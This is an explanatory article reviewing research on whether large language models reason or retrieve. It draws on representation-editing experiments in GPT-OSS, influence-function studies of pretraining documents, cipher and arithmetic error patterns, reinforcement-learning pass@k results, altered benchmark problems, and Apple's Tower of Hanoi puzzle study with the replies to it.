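The researchers then examined seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They looked at the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, the first position where a model has information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector.

For short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the model's own vectors or those from an equation using the roles subject, verb and object. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on syntax, even when the researchers trained the decoder to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead of the sentence. At the end of a sentence, these models seem to store mostly the order of the words, which is a structure, but a fairly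 shallow one.

For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, the decoder exactly reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the vectors given by the equation. McCoy and colleagues take this to suggest that the model's vectors have the structure only approximately, and that the equation provides a cleaner version of it. But the decoder, like a probe, cannot show whether the language model itself uses the information it recovers.

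### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar in GPT-OSS

A second experiment removed the separate decoder. GPT-OSS was given six kinds of problem: short sums, syllogisms, small Python programs and three ways of rewriting an English sentence, such as putting it into the passive. In every layer of the model, the researchers replaced the vectors for all the problem's tokens with vectors computed from equations. They kept the original vectors for the fixed instructions, then let GPT-OSS write its answer.

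Its accuracy hardly changed. The largest average drop, in arithmetic, was 2.36 percentage points. The equations worked best when each token's vector contained information about all the earlier tokens too, and when the roles came from the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". These roles did better than word order on all six tasks, though only slightly on the three grammatical ones. The result for full stops therefore doesn't hold for the model's representations in general.

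Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for more than a good description of this kind. In a classical system, the structure of the symbols has to be what causes the behaviour. The equation makes this easy to test, because it contains a separate term for each pair of word and role. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To move "polite", the researchers calculated

new vector = old vector − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

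and made the corresponding change at each later token whose vector should also contain "polite". GPT-OSS then answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked in 98% of cases when the task was to put a sentence into the present tense. Moving a whole relative clause, which sometimes meant that a verb in the answer had to change from singular to plural, worked in 95.8%. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded in 97.8% of cases. The average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

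McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits only change a word's place in the sequence. They compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places but between different grammatical roles. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place. The same is true in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but there the object is the tutor, not the librarian. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. They mostly failed when swapped between the paired sentences, although with relative clauses some swapped edits worked in 38 to 61% of cases. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure here, but word order or something related to it also has some influence.

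### Words in roles the equation has not seen

An equation that fits well might still amount to a list of separate features like "John-subject". If its vectors are long enough, training can give every pair of word and role its own independent representation, as in the example with cats and dogs. The researchers therefore left some pairs out of the equation's training. If "scientist" as a subject were left out, for instance, the equation would have to represent that pair using what training had established about "scientist" in other roles and about other subjects. This can only work if the network itself combines words and roles in a regular way.

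As a baseline, they took a hypothetical equation that could identify all the words in a sentence but had to guess where the unseen pairs belong. Three unseen pairs can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a guess is right one time in six. The actual equations clearly beat this baseline at the full stops in all seven large models, except in some of the earliest layers, and on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. When they tried the method on a network they had built with separate features for each pair, it failed completely on unseen pairs, as it should.

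Arithmetic was the exception. In the tuning runs, which had two unseen pairs, accuracy was 94 to 100% on the other five tasks but 43% on arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%. This may be because GPT-OSS represents each combination of number and position as a single unit, or because the ten digits give the equation too few examples to learn a general pattern.

The test concerns only the equation's training. GPT-OSS had presumably seen all these words in all these roles during its own training, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat a word in a role that is new to it. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop regular representations only for combinations it has seen. Word2vec, for example, would have no useful vector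 for "queen" if the word were missing from its training text, even if its other vectors were regular.

### Where the structure comes from

Griffiths and colleagues see more reason for optimism in how large language models behave. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure not found in any training sentence. They acknowledge that odd capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. People aren't perfectly systematic either, since their knowledge of the world affects whether they judge an argument to be valid.

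Their main argument is about human minds. Scientists used to treat people's ability to combine ideas and understand new sentences as evidence that people think with symbols. Neural networks can now do much the same, so Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence that the mind's processes use symbols. In their view, symbolic systems such as logic and grammar still describe the problems a mind has to solve. They wrote that defending symbolic processes requires new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems.

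McCoy, who co-wrote that article, has since provided some of this evidence with his colleagues. Because about one edit in ten failed, they think networks such as language models approximate symbolic systems in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense without fully becoming them. They think the deviations may even help with the parts of language that follow no strict rules.

GPT-OSS learned vectors that distinguish a subject's adjective from an object's, although nobody built these roles into it and its training began with predicting tokens. A sceptic can reply that the structure comes from people, since language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems. Both papers acknowledge that training on such systems may be necessary for the structure to emerge, but the claim under examination is about what that training can produce. Children also learn symbolic systems from other people, and we don't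 usually say that this prevents them from reasoning with those systems.

A more serious limitation is that the experimenters chose the roles using their knowledge of each task and wrote the programs that assign a role to every token. Their sentences came from templates, and a short conventional program could solve all six kinds of problem. We can therefore learn little from the equations about ordinary prose, where it is often unclear what the roles would be. The equations also describe the finished vectors without explaining how GPT-OSS produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a bird's feather rather than studying how feathers grow.

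The equations also contain no inference. For the sum 7 + −6 × 3, they have terms for the individual numbers and signs but none for the intermediate result, −18. One syllogism has the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", followed by four possible conclusions. The equations represent each word and its place in these sentences, but no term marks "No gamblers are polite agents" as the conclusion that follows. The part of GPT-OSS that the researchers left in place has to work this out. Without a chain of thought, the model got 76% of the syllogisms right with its own vectors and almost the same share with the equations' vectors, so a structured representation of the premises was not enough to make its conclusions reliable.

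## Tracing answers and errors back to the training data

A model can represent the premises of a problem in a structured way and still take its conclusion from memory. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models generally do something like this, which he calls "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored text exactly, a language model in his view reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so its answer may combine pieces of many documents and match none of them.

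Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning. Part of his evidence comes from block-stacking puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 30% of them, but its performance collapsed when his team disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that doesn't affect conventional planning programs. In a 2026 *Quanta Magazine* article, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he extends the idea to reasoning models. He thinks they absorb examples of what reasoning steps look like and combine them into a plausible result. Most of the time, he says, they "probably are not learning the algorithm". Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, told the magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would".

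If a model retrieves its answers, the training documents that most influence an answer should contain that answer or the steps leading to it, and different questions should depend on different documents. Errors should be most common where the training data contain little to retrieve, such as on rare tasks or questions with unusual answers. If the model has instead learned a procedure, documents that demonstrate it should influence the answers to every question it applies to, and errors should become more common as the number of steps grows.

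### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the prediction about documents on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the results. Since this would cost far too much, they used an influence function, which estimates the result from the model they already had:

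I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the loss on document x, f is the log-probability the model gives to its answer, and ∇ gives the slope with respect to each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. The more sharply it curves, the less a single document can change the parameters.

Suppose a model had only one parameter, the slope of the document's loss was −2, the slope of the answer's log-probability was 3, and the curvature was 4. The influence would be −3 × 1/4 × (−2) = 1.5. Because this is positive, giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more probable.

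The researchers scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The factual questions were similar to "What is the tallest mountain in the world?". The reasoning questions asked for the value of an expression such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps for these reasoning questions.

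They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%. For the smaller model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers counted a reasoning question as answered even if the steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

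The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. The slope of a line is (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), and documents that presented this calculation in code or mathematics were among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions in the larger model and for 16 of the 20 in the smaller one. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This correlation was absent for most factual questions and weak for control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Some of the correlation came from how the steps were formatted.

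The absence of answers from the top 500 documents would mean little if the full set of 5 million didn't contain them either. The researchers searched part of the set and, outside the top 500, found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such answers. The contrast with factual questions is therefore most convincing for arithmetic, and the better evidence for slopes is the documents that did appear in the top 500.

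The collection was also only a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data. The models could have relied on rare documents outside it, which Ruis and colleagues acknowledge would reverse their conclusion. They consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This fits their account less well, because one would expect a general method to draw on a broader set of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, or that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it.

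The scores are also rough estimates, because the researchers had to approximate H, treated attention as fixed, and ignored the models' fine-tuning. But the scores do help identify which documents affect a model. When the researchers removed the documents with the highest influence scores from a set of fine-tuning data and trained a model again, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

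Other researchers change the training data and observe the effect directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, before giving them ordinary text, improved their later training on language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of these sequences improve different algorithmic skills. The sequences contain no facts or worked answers to retrieve later, so the benefit must come from something more general, perhaps a reusable procedure or just a better starting point for the rest of training.

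### Errors that follow the statistics of text

The strongest evidence for retrieval comes from mistakes. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, shifts letters by 13, and people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. To decode "bjy", we go back 13 places from each letter, starting again from Z when we pass A:

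B is letter 2, and 2 − 13 + 26 = 15, which is O.

J is letter 10, and 10 − 13 + 26 = 23, which is W.

Y is letter 25, and 25 − 13 = 12, which is L.

In the rot-13 cipher, which shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, "bjy" decodes to "owl" and "bja" to "own". A simple program decodes both equally well, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a language model would be less accurate when the correct word was less likely. When they encoded the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Across a set of sentences with one odd word like this, it produced the more natural word more often than the correct one. It correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, but only 13% of sentences with their words jumbled.

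They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the encoded text, and the second measures how probable the output is as a piece of text. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so that "owl" fits the code only four times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely after "a bridge of their". Then "own" comes out 250 times as probable as "owl". With perfect decoding, the first factor for "own" would be zero, so the second would make no difference. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually does.

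The frequency of the task mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in explanations of ciphers, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of three. A person who could decode those would have no trouble with a shift of two. GPT-4 got 33% of answers right when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and none when the task was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted words alphabetically much better than in reverse (80% against 32%). It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, both of which are common.

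Some of the errors look like direct retrieval. GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence about a doctor who had founded a university, in which each letter had been shifted ten places in the alphabet. It answered with the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

Even so, GPT-4 decoded some of the jumbled sentences correctly, and they can't have been in its training data, because the researchers had generated them. It may have memorised which letter stands for which in rot-13. That would also explain why it failed at a shift of two. Applying a memorised table of 26 letters to a new sentence is a procedure, although a very narrow one. The researchers asked for answers without a chain of thought, and they claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others.

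These effects also appear in a reasoning model, even though part of its training rewards correct answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was improbable.

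In the initial tests, o1-preview showed almost no gap between common and rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, whereas GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. The gap returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". So the training made the model much better at rare tasks but did not remove its dependence on frequency. These results date from 2024, and the effect may be smaller in current models.

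Familiarity also seems to affect activations. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that harder problems produce last-layer activations in which fewer numbers carry most of the total. When they trained a small transformer from scratch, the inputs it had mastered produced activations spread over more numbers than unfamiliar inputs did. This suggests that networks process familiar and unfamiliar problems differently, but in either case the network could be retrieving an answer or carrying out a procedure.

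### Memory, probability and number of steps

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the same cipher to measure several influences at once. They took seven-letter words, some common, such as "shrines", and others nonsense, such as "xcbrouw", and encoded them with all 25 possible shifts. They then asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode the words one letter at a time in a chain of thought.

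If a model memorises common tasks, its accuracy should jump at a shift of 13, by far the most common. If it counts through the alphabet and occasionally slips, accuracy should fall as the shift grows. Large shifts should then become easier again, because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. The number of steps per letter is therefore

m = min(k, 26 − k)

where k is the shift. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time. A seven-letter word with a shift of 3 takes 21 steps, and the chance of getting all of them right is 0.99²¹ ≈ 81%. With a shift of 12 it takes 84 steps, and the chance falls to 43%. With a shift of 25 it takes only seven steps, and the chance is 93%.

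All three models showed both patterns. Accuracy fell towards the middle shifts and recovered at the largest ones, with a jump at 13. More probable words were also easier to decode. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable ones. With a shift of 4, it decoded 53% and 8%. In a statistical analysis of these influences together, each had a clear effect of its own.

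When GPT-4 had to undo a shift of 20, it sometimes moved the letters back six places. The short way to undo this shift is to move them forward six places, so the model seems to have mixed up the two directions. A system that only recalled similar text would have no particular reason to make this mistake.

Other mistakes show that models favor probable words. A model might work out the letters S, T, A and Z and then answer "STAY". The same tendency can also correct a wrong calculation. For probable words with a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter and still gave the correct word in 55% of cases. The researchers suggest that, for this familiar cipher, GPT-4 could also go directly from the encoded word to the answer.

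Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combines memorisation with a noisy, probabilistic form of reasoning. They studied only one task, which they chose because it let them separate reasoning from memorisation. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to the alphabet.

### What reinforcement learning adds

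If a base model already contains pieces of many solutions, training with rewards may only teach it to find them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

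1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training with rewards, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average is 96%. The trained model's average is only 50%, because it still never solves B.

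The researchers found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems when they had few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

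A model given many attempts might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had written at least one correct chain of thought. The programming solutions had to pass a series of tests, which is very hard to do by guessing.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training with rewards adds no fundamentally new reasoning. One reason could be that rewards only strengthen solutions a model already finds at least occasionally. Starting with easier problems could help, because progress on them might lead to the first successes on harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can enable a model to reason beyond the capacity of its base model. Yue and colleagues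 also expect that larger training runs and better exploration could change their result. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings about smaller, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

Pass@k also doesn't measure reliability. A student who solves a problem once in 128 attempts is much less reliable than one who solves it every time, even though both have written down a correct solution. Reasoning in the behavioural sense requires reaching the right conclusion consistently, so training that makes correct solutions much more frequent can improve reasoning without adding any new ones.

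The finding also does not support the argument that predicting text cannot produce reasoning. If the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, those solutions came from pretraining, which is mostly next-token prediction.

### Results that each view has to explain

The cipher results at large shifts are hard to explain as retrieval. Shifts of 12 and 25 are both uncommon, but the models did better at 25, which can be decoded by moving each letter one step in the opposite direction. A retrieval account must also explain why the same documents influenced answers to slope questions with different numbers. Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieves a formula and inserts the new numbers. But the model still has to do two subtractions and divide one result by the other. If "approximate retrieval" includes these steps, it is compatible with reasoning in the computational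 sense.

The main difficulty for the procedure view is that GPT-4 fails at a shift of two. Anyone who had learned the general method could use it for any shift. A defender can reply that models learn separate, narrow procedures for common tasks, and that the probability of the output then distorts the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds two-digit numbers with a collection of heuristics. This explanation fits the evidence, but if it is right, a correct answer to a familiar problem is weak evidence that a model can solve an unfamiliar one, which weakens the case for reasoning in the behavioural sense.

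Frequency effects alone can't show whether a model learned a procedure or memorised answers, because practice helps with both. Influence functions estimate which documents shaped the model's parameters, but not what the model learned from them. A page about slopes could have taught it to calculate slopes or to imitate the look of a calculation. Telling these apart requires intervening on the model's intermediate results or testing it on problems with no similar solution in the training data.

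## Tests with altered problems and with unsolved ones

Researchers can also test for recall without looking inside the network, by changing a problem in ways that should make no difference. A pupil who can work out the price of three apples can also work out the price of three pears, but one who has memorised the answer key may not be able to. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorisation as reproducing a known sequence of tokens almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording has barely changed.

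Tests with altered problems can mislead. A model can pass by memorising a template with gaps for names and numbers, or fail despite having learned a procedure, because the procedure is unreliable or the change made the problem harder.

### School mathematics with an irrelevant detail

The best-known test of this kind, now mostly of historical interest, is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suspected that some of the original questions had got into the training data.

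Many of these drops were small, and 100 questions measure accuracy only roughly. For a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or three percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results for new names and numbers are not statistically significant under the assumptions of some critics.

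Accuracy dropped much more when the problems included a remark that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

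| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Chance can't explain the last column. The researchers conclude that the models match a problem to solution steps in their training data, where the numbers in a problem are usually needed to solve it. As further evidence, they added to the prompt eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant remark. Some models hardly improved, even though the prompt now contained the correct method, while some weaker models improved a lot.

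Yet o1-mini did most of the kiwi problem correctly. It doubled 44 and added up the three days, and its only mistake was to leave out the small kiwis. Pupils also learn to expect every number in a word problem to matter, so some might make the same mistake. The researchers write that a grade-school student who understood mathematics would perform more consistently, but they give no results from students. Their experiment shows that the models were bad at recognising what was relevant, which is a serious weakness in reasoning, but not that they couldn't carry out several steps in a row.

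They also made problems longer by adding conditions. In one problem, the solver must find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 a minute after ten minutes. The longest version also lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills above $10. With two added conditions, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's stayed about the same, at 94.0%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

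### Removing the correct option

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made a simpler change to multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct one. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". A model has to rule out all three cities instead of choosing the one most strongly associated with Australia.

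The accuracy of the 16 models tested fell by between 10% and 93%. Larger models did not reliably do better, but recent models with special training for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others. Several widely used models scored below the 25% expected from picking at random among four options, so they must have picked wrong options disproportionately or avoided "None of the other answers". This is the sort of association that the popular account of language models describes.

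However, the test does not fully separate reasoning from recall, because a model that has memorised "Canberra" can detect that it is missing from the list. The models did about equally well in English and Spanish, and slightly better on a private set of exam questions than on MMLU, a public set that may have been in their training data. Both results are evidence against near-exact recall as the main source of the models' accuracy on unaltered questions. But removing the correct option lowered their scores more on the public questions, which suggests that they had memorised some of those.

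### Shortcuts and new puzzles

A model can also get the right answer by using a rule the test's designers did not intend. Quanta Magazine describes a Santa Fe Institute study by Melanie Mitchell in which reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles similar to analogies, but used "surface-level shortcuts". Suppose the largest shape turns red in every example, and it always happens to be on the left. A model that colours the leftmost shape will be right until the largest one appears somewhere else. Mitchell told the magazine that to trust these systems, we need them to get the right answer for the right reason.

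High scores on such puzzles are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the intended concept. But a model that uses a shortcut has still inferred a rule from a few examples and applied it to a new case, so the finding is better evidence that the model reasons poorly than that it doesn't reason at all.

In games with unknown rules, a player who infers a wrong rule soon fails. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models, since replaced by newer ones, went wrong in such games. Opus 4.7 tended to adopt a false rule and keep acting on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to describe the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. In a game based on reflection, it mentioned the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Thinking about familiar games seems to have made it harder for the model to understand this one.

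Models have also done well on puzzles that were certainly new. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), McCarty and Morales gave people and language models instructions for building a picture in the mind. One puzzle, from a 1989 study, is to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales wrote 48 new puzzles and added 12 old ones. A hundred people averaged 54.7% of the maximum score, and the best models beat that average by 9.4 to 12.2%. Reasoning models did best when they could write more before answering.

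The models could not have recalled the answers to most of these puzzles, but they might have guessed some. Two circles next to each other suggest glasses, even without the remaining instructions. The comparison with people was also uneven, because people had to listen to the instructions and couldn't draw, while the models had them in writing and could write out intermediate steps. Still, the result shows that language models can sometimes solve altered or unfamiliar problems.

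### Apple's puzzles

Another way to alter a problem is to make it longer without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

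A short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. Moving the smaller stack works the same way. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of red and blue checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river. In the river puzzle, each person has an agent and may not be with another person's agent unless their own agent is also there.

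The researchers tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 times at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size it was close to zero. The reasoning models did better than ordinary versions of the same models on medium-sized puzzles, but both failed on large ones. The reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were still well below their length limit.

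Then the researchers put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. They still failed at about the same puzzle size. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the study as further evidence that even reasoning models cannot reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on.

Difficulty also didn't depend only on the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but it couldn't get three pairs of people across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river puzzle is rarer on the web. If so, the result resembles GPT-4's success with common ciphers and failure with rare ones.

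### Replies to Apple

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, identified a clear mistake in the river experiment. The researchers had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and counted every model's answer to them as a failure.

Lawsen also argued that models fail on large towers because the list of moves becomes too long. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. He replied that models often cut their answers short before they have to. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

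When he asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. This is good evidence that the models had the procedure in some form, but weak evidence that they worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. The result also helps explain why supplying the procedure made no difference, since the models already had it but could not carry it out for hundreds of moves.

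Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length explained the failures, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the resulting position before asking for more. It still failed at about eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the only cause. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

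When the test included only solvable river puzzles, however, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Puzzles with a boat that size have a simple solution. One pair can stay with the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time, which is always safe because nobody ever leaves their own agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 99 trips over and 98 back, all following the same pattern. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. Still, a correct list of nearly 200 crossings shows that it could follow a simple procedure through many steps without a mistake.

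### Why a small error rate can look like a collapse

As with the ciphers, small errors add up. A model that makes each move correctly with probability p solves the Tower of Hanoi with n disks with probability

P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.99, this gives 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and less than 1% for nine. Accuracy falls steeply because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even though the chance of an error on each move stays the same. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't help, since the total number of moves stays the same. A person who knew the method might also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't know it.

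This explanation is incomplete, because a constant error rate would not make the first mistake tend to come earlier in larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzle seems to have made the model worse at individual moves.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A program checked every solution. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than half. Progress on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

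They interpret sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching because they expect a model following an algorithm to get worse gradually. The formula above, which they also use, shows that such a model would not get worse gradually on the Tower of Hanoi. Their finding about progress on different puzzles is better evidence for their view, because a general ability to follow rules should help with all the puzzles.

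Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem, but that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The newest OpenAI model that Utsho and colleagues tested was the older GPT-5 Pro, so their study doesn't test his claim about newer models.

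The models tested on the puzzles stopped reaching correct conclusions when only the length of a problem changed, which is good evidence that they did not reason reliably in the behavioural sense. These failures are weak evidence that the models had no procedure, because a system without one would be unlikely to produce a hundred correct moves in a row.

### Which weaknesses persist

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed the research on such mistakes. They report that models still give different answers when someone changes the order of the information, rephrases a question without changing its logic, or adds irrelevant details. Earlier information in a text also interferes with later corrections much more in models than in people. For example, if a story moves a key from a drawer to a coat and then to a car, a model may still place it in the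 drawer.

Models have improved at tests of whether they can keep track of other people's beliefs. In one such test, the model must predict what someone will think is in a closed box with the wrong label. GPT-3 mostly failed these tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard ones. Small changes to the problems can still make them answer wrongly. Developers can often reduce a weakness in one setting, only for it to return in another.

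Song and colleagues trace these problems partly to next-token training, which favours likely continuations over careful reasoning, and partly to the way attention spreads over a complicated text. Some also come from human mistakes in the training data, such as favouring evidence for what one already believes. They don't take a position on whether models reason as people do. Much of the evidence they review comes from models that were no longer the strongest in early 2026, so it can't establish how common these problems are in the latest ones.

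### Problems nobody had solved

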